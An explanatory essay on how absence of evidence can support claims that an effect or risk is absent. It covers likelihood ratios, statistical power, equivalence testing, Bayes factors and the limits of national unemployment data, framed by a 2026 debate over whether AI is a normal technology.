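# Showing That a Risk or an Effect Is Absent: Standards of Evidence and the Burden of Proof

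## What does it mean to say that an effect or a risk is absent, and can it be shown?

A null claim is a claim that an effect or a risk is absent, or too small to matter. People make such claims about minimum wages and jobs, food additives, particle colliders and, lately, artificial intelligence. They are hard to support because whoever makes one has to argue from the lack of an event. How well that works depends a good deal on the subject. Economists judge most effects from statistics on many people, and a change that affects millions of workers will usually leave some trace in the figures. But anyone who wants to rule out a catastrophe has to do so before it has ever happened.

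This difference was central to an exchange about AI in May 2026. A year earlier, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), had argued that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and that people should stop picturing it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) thought that much of the evidence fitted this thesis. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable to automation.

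He did not extend the verdict to AI's dangers. In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report his reasons. He holds that AI's capabilities are emergent and that some of the risks are unknown even to the developers, which justifies "extraordinary" government measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan do not accuse him of inconsistency, because their own conclusions about jobs and misuse rest on different arguments. They base their conclusion about jobs on the speed of diffusion, since firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes employment. Their conclusion about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares. Attackers do not have to wait for a company to reorganise, so a reader can accept the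 first argument and reject the second without contradiction.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that the danger is absent either. They agree that AI poses misuse risks, and they expect poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids to be in real trouble. They disagree with Thompson about the remedy, and about how much justification a government needs before it restricts something because of harm it only anticipates. But neither mass unemployment nor an AI catastrophe happened in the same three and a half years, and it is fair to ask why that record should count for so much in one case and so little in the other.

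### What "no effect" can mean

Suppose a factory manager says that a new solvent has had no effect on her workers' health. She could mean any of these:

- Nobody has looked. No doctor has examined the workers, so no doctor has reported an illness.
- Somebody looked and found nothing.
- Any effect is smaller than a stated size, say one extra case of liver disease per thousand workers.
- The effect is exactly zero.
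- There is no effect yet. The workers are well after two years with a solvent whose damage might take ten years to appear.

In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Tom Standage (2011) points out that in ordinary speech "lack of evidence of harm" can mean both that a thing is safe as far as anyone can tell and that nobody can yet be sure. He has in mind a case where people have searched hard for harm, but the phrase is just as true where nobody has searched. If no doctor has examined a workforce, for example, there may be no record of illness even if the workers are ill.

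Data alone cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, because every study has a limit to what it can detect, and an effect below that limit would look the same as none. There can be other good grounds for claiming zero, such as evidence that a solvent never leaves a sealed pipe, but health records add little to that argument. In practice, the claim worth making is usually that any effect is smaller than a stated size. An ordinary significance test does not establish this, because it checks whether the data would be surprising if the effect were zero.

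"None yet" needs the most care because so many claims about AI have this form. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that many risks widely predicted to be imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, "have not materialized". That is fair evidence against the predictions that these risks were imminent. It is evidence about an election five years later, with better models, only to the extent that whatever prevented the manipulation still works.

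### Harm, risk and two kinds of mistake

A risk is a chance of harm, so it can be present even when no harm occurs. If a hundred houses have the same faulty wiring, and each has a one in a hundred chance of burning down this year, probably no more than two will burn. The owners of the other houses ran the same risk as anyone whose house burned. An insurer with a hundred thousand such houses could estimate the risk accurately from the number of fires. The owner of a single house cannot, and would learn more by having an electrician inspect the wiring.

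This is a large part of the difference between economic effects and catastrophes. Job losses fall on many people separately, so we can observe how often they happen. A global catastrophe would affect everyone at once, and there is only one world to observe. Claims about its risk therefore have to draw on something other than a count of past harms, and they can be well founded even when that count is zero. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous for general release, an episode that Thompson (2026) discussed that April. Anthropic was making a claim about what people could do with the model's hacking skill rather than reporting damage.

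A false positive is concluding that an effect or risk exists when it does not, and a false negative is concluding that it does not exist when it does. With the solvent, a false positive means the factory loses a useful product, and a false negative means some workers lose their health. People who weigh those losses differently will ask for different amounts of evidence.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before people accept a claim or act on it. Criminal courts use "beyond reasonable doubt", and civil courts in many countries use something closer to "more likely than not". The burden of proof determines which party must supply the evidence, and therefore which party loses if nobody supplies it.

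The burden of proof and the standard of proof are easy to confuse. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% probable that a solvent is harmless, and the standard is 95%. If the manufacturer must prove that the solvent is harmless, it fails and the solvent comes off the market. If the regulator must prove that the solvent is harmful, it falls even further short, at 30%, and the solvent stays. The outcome changes only because the burden moved, since the evidence and the standard are the same in both cases. If the standard were "more likely than not", the manufacturer would win whichever side had the burden. Who has the burden therefore matters most when the standard is high and the evidence is middling, as is roughly the case in many arguments about new technology.

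### Whether one can prove a negative

Standage has often heard people demand that a technology be "proven to do no harm". He considers this impossible because nobody can prove that there are no black swans. Even after you have looked for harm in every way you can think of, it may still be somewhere you did not look.

The philosopher Steven Hales (2007), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, rejects the popular saying that you can't prove a negative, and as a point of logic he is right. Logicians can derive one negative, the law of non-contradiction, that no proposition is both true and false. Euclid proved another, that there is no largest prime number. Any provable claim can also be rewritten as a negative by denying its denial.

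Standage has noticed a real asymmetry: one black swan proves that black swans exist, but a thousand white ones do not prove that there are none. The saying wrongly attributes this asymmetry to negative claims. "All swans are white" contains no negative and is just as hard to prove, while "There is no elephant in this room" is a negative that one glance can confirm. The difficulty depends on whether the search is bounded, meaning that there is a finite set of places to check and that someone who checked them all would notice the thing if it were there. "No worker at this plant developed liver disease last year" is bounded, provided that a doctor examined everyone. "This solvent will never harm anybody" is unbounded because it covers every future worker at every dose. Standage's warning applies to unbounded claims, and people go wrong when they apply it to claims they could check.

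Boundedness also comes in degrees. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, borrow the example of a railway timetable. A timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if Hatfield is not listed for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train does not stop there. They then imagine a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation, but it shows that he is if everybody has replied. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

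An unbounded claim that something is absent cannot be proved. A believer in Bigfoot, for example, can always say that the creature is hiding in the next stand of trees. The evidence against Bigfoot is inductive, and induction never gives certainty. Hales points out that this is also true of positive claims, including the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who rejects a null claim merely because it is uncertain would also have to reject most of what anybody knows about the world, so it is more sensible to judge the claim by the strength of the evidence for it.

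Hales also gives an argument about unicorns: if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record; there is none; so unicorns never existed. The argument is valid, so its strength depends on the first premise. Hales states that premise as a certainty for the sake of the logic, but it is only probable to some degree, and perhaps not very probable for a rare animal, since few animals become fossils. To judge how good the argument is, we need a way to include that probability.

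### How much finding nothing is worth

The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. When the observation is that a search found nothing, the ratio is

P(nothing found | absent) / P(nothing found | present)

where the upright bar means "given that the effect is". The top number is one minus the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the search reports an effect when there is none. The bottom number is one minus the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the effect if it were there. To update a belief, multiply the odds that the effect is absent by the ratio.

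If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the top number is 0.95. With a detection probability of 90%, the bottom number is 0.10 and the ratio is 9.5, so someone who began at even odds should now think the effect is about 90% likely to be absent. With a detection probability of only 10%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06, and the same person moves from 50% to 51%, although in both cases the searcher can truthfully report having looked and found no evidence of an effect.

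| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio for finding nothing | Probability of absence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95 | 99% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the search is equally likely to raise an alarm whether the effect is present or absent, so neither an alarm nor the lack of one is evidence about the effect.

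The conclusion to draw from a null result also depends on how likely the effect seemed beforehand, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. Someone who was 90% sure that the effect was present, and then learns that a search with a 90% detection probability found nothing, should now put the odds at about even. Someone who was 99% sure that the effect was absent is still about 99% sure after a search with a 10% detection probability finds nothing, and may well credit the search with confidence they already had.

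This makes Thompson's split verdict look less odd. If AI had already put a tenth of the workforce out of a job, the unemployment rate would almost certainly have risen well above 5 percent. A low rate is therefore strong evidence against displacement on that scale, but much weaker evidence against displacement of 0.2 percent of the workforce. If AI carries a small yearly chance of helping somebody start a pandemic, three and a half years without one would still be the most likely outcome. The ratio is therefore close to one, and those years should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

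### Fossils and fishing nets

The philosopher Elliott Sober showed in a 2009 paper that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be right as it stands. His main example is the missing fossil. Suppose that finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor. Such a find is then more probable if they do share one than if they do not. It follows by arithmetic that failing to find the fossil is more probable if they do not. The failure is therefore always evidence against a common ancestor, provided that somebody searched.

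Failure to find an intermediate fossil may be very slight evidence against common ancestry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding one is 2% if there was a common ancestor and 0.1% if there was not. Finding one would multiply the odds in favour of common ancestry by 20, while failing to find one would multiply the odds against it by only about 1.02. Palaeontologists can therefore give great weight to one fossil and little to its absence without being inconsistent. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong because absence does count as evidence, but that evidence is often weak enough that the slogan is about right in practice.

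Sober also raises a problem about method, using an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A man fishes a lake and finds that every fish in his net is more than ten inches long. He is inclined to conclude that the lake contains no small fish, until he notices that the holes in his net are too wide to hold one. He would have caught no small fish even if the lake were full of them. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the method of observation determines what the observer can see. In the terms used above, the detection probability for small fish is zero.

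Selection effects also limit what repeated searches can show. If searches are independent, their chances of missing an effect multiply, so about 22 searches that each have a 10% chance of detecting it are worth one search with a 90% chance. Studies that share a blind spot are not independent, and any number of them are worth no more than one.

### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, with the stock example "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn think the textbooks are wrong about what is at fault in such arguments. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), they argue that the standard examples are weak inductive arguments, with nothing unsound about their form.

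The argument "Drug A is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed" has the same form as many textbook fallacies, yet toxicologists rely on it. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) explains that its strength depends on the test's sensitivity (what this report calls the detection probability), how rarely the test gives false alarms, and how probable toxicity seemed beforehand. Arguments of this form for the existence of ghosts are weak because people have little confidence that anyone could detect a ghost, and few thought ghosts likely to begin with. With a good test and a reasonable prior probability, an argument of the same form can be convincing.

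The account also explains why negative evidence tends to be weaker than positive evidence. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever a test performs better than chance and has a lower rate of false alarms than of misses. Many clinical tests meet these conditions, as does the worked example above. With a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive result raises confidence in the conclusion it supports from 50% to about 95%, while a negative result raises it only to about 90%.

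They also tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should now be. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones, averaging 4.53 and 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with arguments from a reliable source averaging 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21.

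A second experiment addressed the objection that the ghost argument is worse than the drug argument because it draws a positive conclusion from a lack of disproof. In one scenario, participants judged whether a book was on a library shelf. They were more willing to infer that it was there because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.16) than to infer that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as there (4.0). So even an inference from a lack of disproof to a positive conclusion seems acceptable when the records are of the right kind. Ratings by undergraduates cannot show that an inference is valid. The case for validity rests on the probability theory, and the experiments mainly show that the theory does not seriously conflict with ordinary judgement.

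### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who believe a null claim have not searched for evidence themselves. They rely on others to have looked, and take the absence of any report to mean that nothing was found. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this kind of inference, notably in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He gives five conditions under which it yields knowledge, which Bayruns García sets out in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. The conditions are that there is a source disposed to report on such matters, that it reliably uncovers and publishes them, that it has had enough time to do so, that it has not reported anything, and that a report would have reached the listener.

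Bayruns García illustrates the good case with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rightly dismisses the claim, because the newspapers would have reported it. The bad case is Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker tells him that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim dismisses this too, reasoning that he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the story the co-worker is right, but prejudice has kept the matter out of the paper. Jim's reasoning has the same form as Victoria's, but the coverage he relies on is incomplete. He is badly placed to notice this, because the injustice that reduces the reporting also makes him less able to sense that anything is missing from it.

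Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, extend the idea from news to sources in general, including eyesight. They argue that if a source makes evidence available for nearly every truth in some domain, and only for truths, then a lack of good evidence for a claim in that domain is itself good evidence that the claim is false. This condition is demanding, and whether it is met depends on the source and the domain. The same newspaper can meet it for declarations of war but not for police conduct.

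Goldberg's conditions help break a detection probability into its parts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody uncovers a problem, a 90% chance that they then publish it in time, and a 90% chance that the report then reaches you. Together these give a detection probability of 73% and a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, compared with 9.5 if the overall detection probability were 90%. One of the three probabilities may be close to zero if a company has reason to keep the harm quiet, or if the harm takes a decade to appear.

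### Where the detection probability comes from

This arithmetic needs a detection probability, which people often guess. That is a serious objection, because the result depends mostly on the guess. If we know only that a search had between a 50% and a 95% chance of finding the effect, the likelihood ratio lies somewhere between 1.9 and 19. The errors are worst when the claimed probability is high. A searcher who claims a detection probability of 99% when the truth is 90% has overstated the evidence tenfold, and hardly anybody can tell those two figures apart by feel.

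This is less of a problem for Hahn and Oaksford, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, since a guess can state what someone believes. But two people with different guesses will then draw different conclusions from the same absence of evidence, without either making an error. For this reason, a commentary on Sober's paper suggests keeping the old slogan in a narrower form: absence of evidence can give a person grounds for belief, but it is *objective* evidence of absence only where the probabilities behind it are also objective. That seems a reasonable requirement for a null claim meant to persuade people who don't share its author's hunches. Even a guess has some value once its author writes it down, because critics can then dispute the number directly.

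The probability that a method would detect a real effect can sometimes be measured. A laboratory can run its toxicity test on chemicals already known to be toxic and count the misses. An economist can check whether the same data and method would have detected an earlier shock of known size. Both procedures need cases in which the effect was present. There are no such cases for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the detection probability has to come from a model of how the catastrophe would come about and what warning it would give. The null claim can be no more secure than that model.

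## How can a study show that an effect is too small to matter?

An economist who studies thousands of workers can calculate how likely a sample of that size is to reveal an effect of a given size. Statisticians call this probability the study's power.

In an invented example, an economist estimates that a rise in the minimum wage reduced restaurant employment by 0.5%. The standard error, which measures how much such estimates typically vary from one sample of restaurants to another, is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −3.4% to +2.4%. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of studies. Economists call an estimate statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. This interval includes zero, so the economist has found no significant effect.

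She would be wrong to report that the minimum wage did not affect employment, because the interval also includes a loss of 3%. The data fit a loss of 1% and no loss equally well, since both lie half a point from the estimate. The World Bank's development blog gives a starker example, in which the gap between men and women is 30 percentage points with a standard error of 20 points. That gap is not significant either, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that men and women are the same.

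### Trials too small to find anything

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), the best-known warning on this subject, objects to calling a medical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. It describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. If the difference they cared about had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. That is no higher than the test's false-alarm rate, so the lack of a significant result was no evidence against such a difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure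 rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Mistakes like this can last for years. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but when researchers pooled the results, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the long delay in recognising streptokinase's value on the lack of significance in most of the individual trials.

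### The smallest effect a study could find

Power refers to an effect of a particular size, so "this study had high power" means little without that size. Researchers often report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples will give a smaller estimate, so power is only 50%. Raising power to 80% requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. In the minimum wage study, the minimum detectable effect is 4.2%.

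For an experiment that compares two groups, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, after allowing for whatever else the researcher has controlled for, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 400 people in each, the minimum detectable effect is 0.2 standard deviations. To halve it, the researcher needs four times as many people, so small effects are expensive to rule out.

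An estimate can be statistically significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate of two standard errors is significant, even though a study would often miss a true effect of that size.

Researchers with an insignificant result sometimes calculate power by assuming that the true effect equals their own estimate. This "observed power" is the p-value in another form, so every insignificant result will seem to come from a weak study. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments on 800 people, where the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations and the real power was 81%. In the experiments with insignificant results, the estimate averaged 0.1 standard deviations and observed power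 averaged 30%. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends on the standard error and not on the estimate.

### The equivalence test

The minimum detectable effect describes what a study was likely to find. To support a null claim, the economist needs to show what her data exclude, and the standard tool is the equivalence test. In an ordinary significance test, she assumes that the effect is zero and checks whether the data contradict her. In an equivalence test, she assumes that the effect is large enough to matter, and the data have to contradict that. The usual version, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann set out in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests:

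1. Choose the smallest effect of interest. Suppose that a change in employment of less than 3% in either direction would not alter anyone's view of the policy. The margin then runs from −3% to +3%.
2. Assume that the true effect is −3% or worse. The estimate of −0.5% is 2.5 points above that, or 1.67 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so the data just about exclude a loss that large.
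3. Assume that the true effect is +3% or more. The estimate is 3.5 points below that, or 2.33 standard errors, so the data exclude a gain that large as well.
4. Conclude that the effect is too small to matter only if both tests succeed.

The economist can get the same answer by calculating the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and checking whether all of it lies inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough because each test has a 5% risk of error and only one of the two errors is possible, since the true effect cannot be both below −3% and above +3%. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, recommends the same interval for working out which effects a study rules out, and thinks economists who use the 95% interval for this are being stricter than they need to be.

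| Standard error | 90% interval | Margin of 3% | Margin of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.97% to +1.97% | Passes | Fails |
| 0.5 | −1.32% to +0.32% | Passes | Passes |

The estimate is −0.5% in both rows. With the larger standard error, the null claim depends entirely on whether a loss of between 2% and 3% matters.

That study was also lucky to pass. Even if the minimum wage had no effect, a study with a standard error of 1.5 would pass a 3% margin only about 28% of the time, because the estimate would have to land within about half a point of zero. To have an 80% chance of passing, a study needs a standard error of about a third of the margin. Anyone who hopes to support a null claim should check this before collecting data.

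Failing an equivalence test does not show that there is an effect. If the data exclude neither zero nor an effect that matters, the result is inconclusive, and the researcher should say so. An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible. With an estimate of −1% and a standard error of 0.4, the economist could be confident that the minimum wage reduced employment, but by less than 2%. This happens often in very large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used equivalence tests because, with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even a trivial departure from chance would have been statistically significant.

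None of these calculations allows for bias, because the standard error measures only chance variation between samples. If restaurants that closed dropped out of the data, the estimate would miss the jobs lost there, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

### Bayes factors

The main alternative to an equivalence test is the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio again, with "no effect" as one hypothesis and some rival as the other. It measures degrees of support, whereas an equivalence test gives only a pass or a fail. But the researcher has to state how large the effect would be if the rival were true, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

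In the minimum wage study with the standard error of 1.5, the data fit no effect and a loss of exactly 1% of jobs equally well, so the ratio is 1. The data are 3.8 times as likely under no effect as under a loss of 3%, and nearly 800 times as likely as under a loss of 6%.

Few people would defend a single figure, so researchers usually spread the rival hypothesis over a range of sizes and average the results. If the rival is a bell curve centred on zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1%, 2.1 with 3%, and 6.4 with 10%. The factor rises only because the rival becomes less plausible, with most of its weight on huge changes in employment that the data contradict. A researcher can therefore make the factor as large as she likes by widening the curve.

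A Bayes factor is informative only if the rival hypothesis is one that people who believe in the effect would accept. If opponents of the minimum wage expect it to eliminate 2% of jobs, the researcher should test the hypothesis of no effect against a 2% loss. The choice between Bayesian and conventional methods may matter less than the choice of effect size. Fitzgerald cites simulations in which Bayesian and conventional equivalence tests reached fairly similar conclusions, though the Bayesian tests could have more power.

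### How well do published null claims hold up?

Equivalence tests are routine in medicine but still unusual in economics. To find out what difference they would make, Fitzgerald searched the abstracts of articles published in the five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. He found 279 null claims in 158 articles. More than 72% were unqualified statements that an effect or pattern was absent, with no mention of significance, size or a lack of evidence. Others were worded more carefully, such as the abstract of a trial in which about 400 people in Chennai slept 27 minutes more a night, which reported "no detectable effects" on cognition, productivity or well-being. That phrase is accurate, but readers can interpret it only if they know how small an effect the trial could have detected.

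Using public data, he could reproduce the 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims, in 81 articles. He converted them to two common scales and tested them against margins of 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome and a partial correlation of 0.1. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, after accounting for the other variables in the analysis.

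Both margins are lenient. Over a quarter of the effects that economists publish are smaller than a partial correlation of 0.1. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, if half of a group would normally have jobs, a researcher would treat a fall in employment from 50% to just above 40% as negligible.

For the average claim, between 36% and 39% of the supporting estimates failed when the threshold for a negligible effect was 0.2 standard deviations, and between 61% and 63% failed when it was a correlation of 0.1, depending on how he averaged across claims and articles. He also surveyed 62 researchers. The median respondent would tolerate a failure rate of 11% to 13% but predicted one of 35% to 38%, so researchers seem to have already distrusted these claims. Lowering the failure rate for correlations to 13% would require treating a correlation of 0.317 as practically zero, although it is larger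 than nearly three quarters of published effects.

Fitzgerald concludes that economists make false negatives at an unacceptable rate, but his failure rates do not measure that directly. An estimate that fails an equivalence test does not rule out an effect large enough to matter, but such an effect may not exist. The median estimate in his sample was only 0.036 standard deviations, and imprecision caused more of the failures than large estimates did. The median claim also rested on four estimates, and one precise estimate can be enough to support a claim even if the other three are imprecise. His results are therefore strong evidence that many authors claimed more than their data supported, but weaker evidence about how many of the claims are false.

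Estimates in economics are often imprecise. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017) gathered more than 64,000 estimates from 159 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Because the true effects are unknown, they used averages of the published estimates in each research area instead. They counted an estimate as adequately powered if its standard error was smaller than the average for its area divided by 2.8. In half of the areas, about 90% of the estimates were underpowered, and median power was 18% or less. At 18% power, an insignificant result has a likelihood ratio of 1.16, which would raise someone's confidence that the effect is absent from 50% to 54%.

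In Fitzgerald's sample, by contrast, most estimates had at least 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible because Ioannidis and colleagues measured power to detect effects of the size economists typically find, and 0.2 standard deviations is large for economics. A study that can rule out an effect that large may still be nearly useless for ruling out a typical one.

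Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is. A later analysis by Askarov and colleagues put median power in leading economics journals at only 7%. Replication Index's *Credibility in Economics* objects that the median is misleading, since mean power in the same data was about 27%, and estimates that about 70% of the significant findings would be significant again if the studies were repeated. That estimate is reassuring about the effects that economists report. It is not reassuring about their null claims, because the article treats low power as mainly a source of false negatives.

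Economists also have some reason not to publish null results. Fitzgerald cites work by Chopra and colleagues on a "null result penalty", the tendency of researchers to see null results as lower in quality and harder to publish. In his own survey, the average respondent's tolerance for false positives in top journals was 4.6 percentage points lower than for false negatives. He suggests that the penalty is partly rational, because an editor often cannot tell from statistical insignificance alone whether the effect is small or the measurement poor. An equivalence test would help to distinguish the two. The missing null results also distort the rest of the literature. When Ioannidis and colleagues averaged only the adequately powered estimates, they found that nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two.

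### Who should choose the margin?

In the minimum wage example, an economist who saw the interval of −2.97% to +1.97% before choosing her margin could pick 3% and call the effect negligible. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case of a researcher who always sets the margin just outside the interval. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the margin is 0.51. This researcher will claim equivalence every time, whatever the true effect, so the 5% limit on false claims no longer holds.

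Some argue that a margin chosen late can still be valid if the data had no influence on the choice. Drug regulators have sometimes accepted a margin that nobody had specified in advance, because it was already standard in the field. Choosing a margin early does not guarantee that it is sound. A researcher who wants a null result can commit in advance to a margin so wide that almost any study would pass, and preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting the data) does not prevent this.

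Both problems are reasons to have someone other than the researchers choose the margin. Campbell and Gustafson recommend an independent party, as in drug trials, and suggest that psychology journals adopt default margins in standard units. Fitzgerald would survey independent experts or the people affected about the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. His approach seems better suited to economics than a default margin, because a change of 0.2 standard deviations might be trivial on a mood questionnaire but disastrous in an employment rate.

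Another response is to report the interval and leave the margin to the reader. Campbell and Gustafson accept this as a fallback, though they say it "lacks the formalism of equivalence testing". Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, think it should be normal practice. They want researchers to report the smallest bound the data support, which in the minimum wage study is 2.97%. If the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance, this bound will be at least as large as the true effect in 95% of studies, and a policymaker can use it to limit the loss from a decision.

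Critics reply that the data are bound to pass a margin of 2.97%, because the margin was calculated from them, and that an identical second study would have only about an even chance of passing it. Koobs and Koning accept the point about repetition but consider it irrelevant, because the figure is a limit on the effect and not a hypothesis to confirm. They seem right, provided that nobody presents the limit as a margin the study set out to meet.

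Some AI researchers already observe this distinction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, calls its data-derived limits "exclusion bounds" and does not call them proof of equivalence. In one replication with a sample of 33, the estimate was close to zero, but the data could exclude only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper classes the result as inconclusive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the more traditional method of fixing a margin before the experiment, in this case 0.4 standardised units. One of its intervals, from −0.334 to 0.139, lies inside that margin but would not fit within a margin of 0.2. The paper reports the interval as well as the verdict, so a reader who thinks 0.4 is too generous can see this.

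Someone still has to decide how large an effect matters, but reporting the interval lets the people who face the consequences make that decision. A restaurant chain that could cope with any loss of staff below 3% can treat the minimum wage study as reassuring, but a labour ministry that would act on a 2% loss needs a more precise study.

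## What can national statistics show about the absence of an economic effect?

People who claim that something has had no effect on jobs often cite no study, only the fact that the national unemployment rate has hardly moved. If unemployment is flat, we can be confident that there has been no effect as large and sudden as that of Covid-19 in April 2020, when much of the United States closed and unemployment rose from 4.4% to 14.8% in one month.

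A flat job total is much weaker evidence against an effect that is small, slow or confined to a few people than against one like the pandemic's, which was large, sudden and widespread. A real effect can leave the total unchanged in several ways.

### Dilution

Suppose something doubles the unemployment rate from 3% to 6% among a group that makes up 5% of workers. Those workers would notice, but the national rate would rise by only 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 percentage points.

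The US unemployment rate comes from a survey that attempts to reach about 60,000 households a month, so it fluctuates a little by chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* that a one-month change in September 2025 had to reach 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90% level. A rise of 0.15 points would not be significant by that standard, even if it all came in one month.

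The threshold can also be used to estimate the survey's power. At the 90% level, the threshold equals 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error of a monthly change is about 0.13 percentage points. The table shows how likely a statistically significant change would be if unemployment doubled from 3% to 6% in one month, for groups of different sizes.

| Share of workers affected | Rise in the national rate | Chance of a significant change |
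|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 11% |
| 5% | 0.15 points | 32% |
| 10% | 0.30 points | 76% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | Over 99% |

Even with no effect, the chance of a significant change would be 10%, so the survey is nearly useless for detecting the effect in the first row. In the 5% case, a month without a significant change has a probability of 0.90 if there is no effect and 0.68 if there is one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, which would raise someone's confidence that there was no effect from 50% to 57%. The smallest effect that the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.32 percentage points. To raise the national rate by that much, unemployment among the affected 5% would have to rise from 3% to more than 9%.

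A slow rise is even harder to see from month to month. US unemployment rose from 4% to about 4.5% over 2025, as the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) describes in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, but no monthly change that year was statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found only two significant monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026, both in 2024.

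Longer comparisons work better. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for movements of at least 0.3 points over three months, a method that detected the increase by September 2025. But a longer comparison leaves more time for other things to change, including how the statistics are calculated. The share of Americans in the labour force (those working or looking for work) appeared to fall by 0.62 points in the year to March 2026, well beyond the 0.36 needed for significance. New population estimates accounted for 0.4 points of the fall, and the remaining 0.22 was not significant.

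### Gains that cancel losses

National employment is a net figure, so a small change can hide larger gains and losses that offset each other. In November 2026 the US economy lost a net 6,000 jobs. The breakdown in Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, includes losses of 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transport and warehousing, and gains of 17,000 in health care and 13,000 in manufacturing. The sector figures are also net, since some hospitals were presumably cutting staff while others hired.

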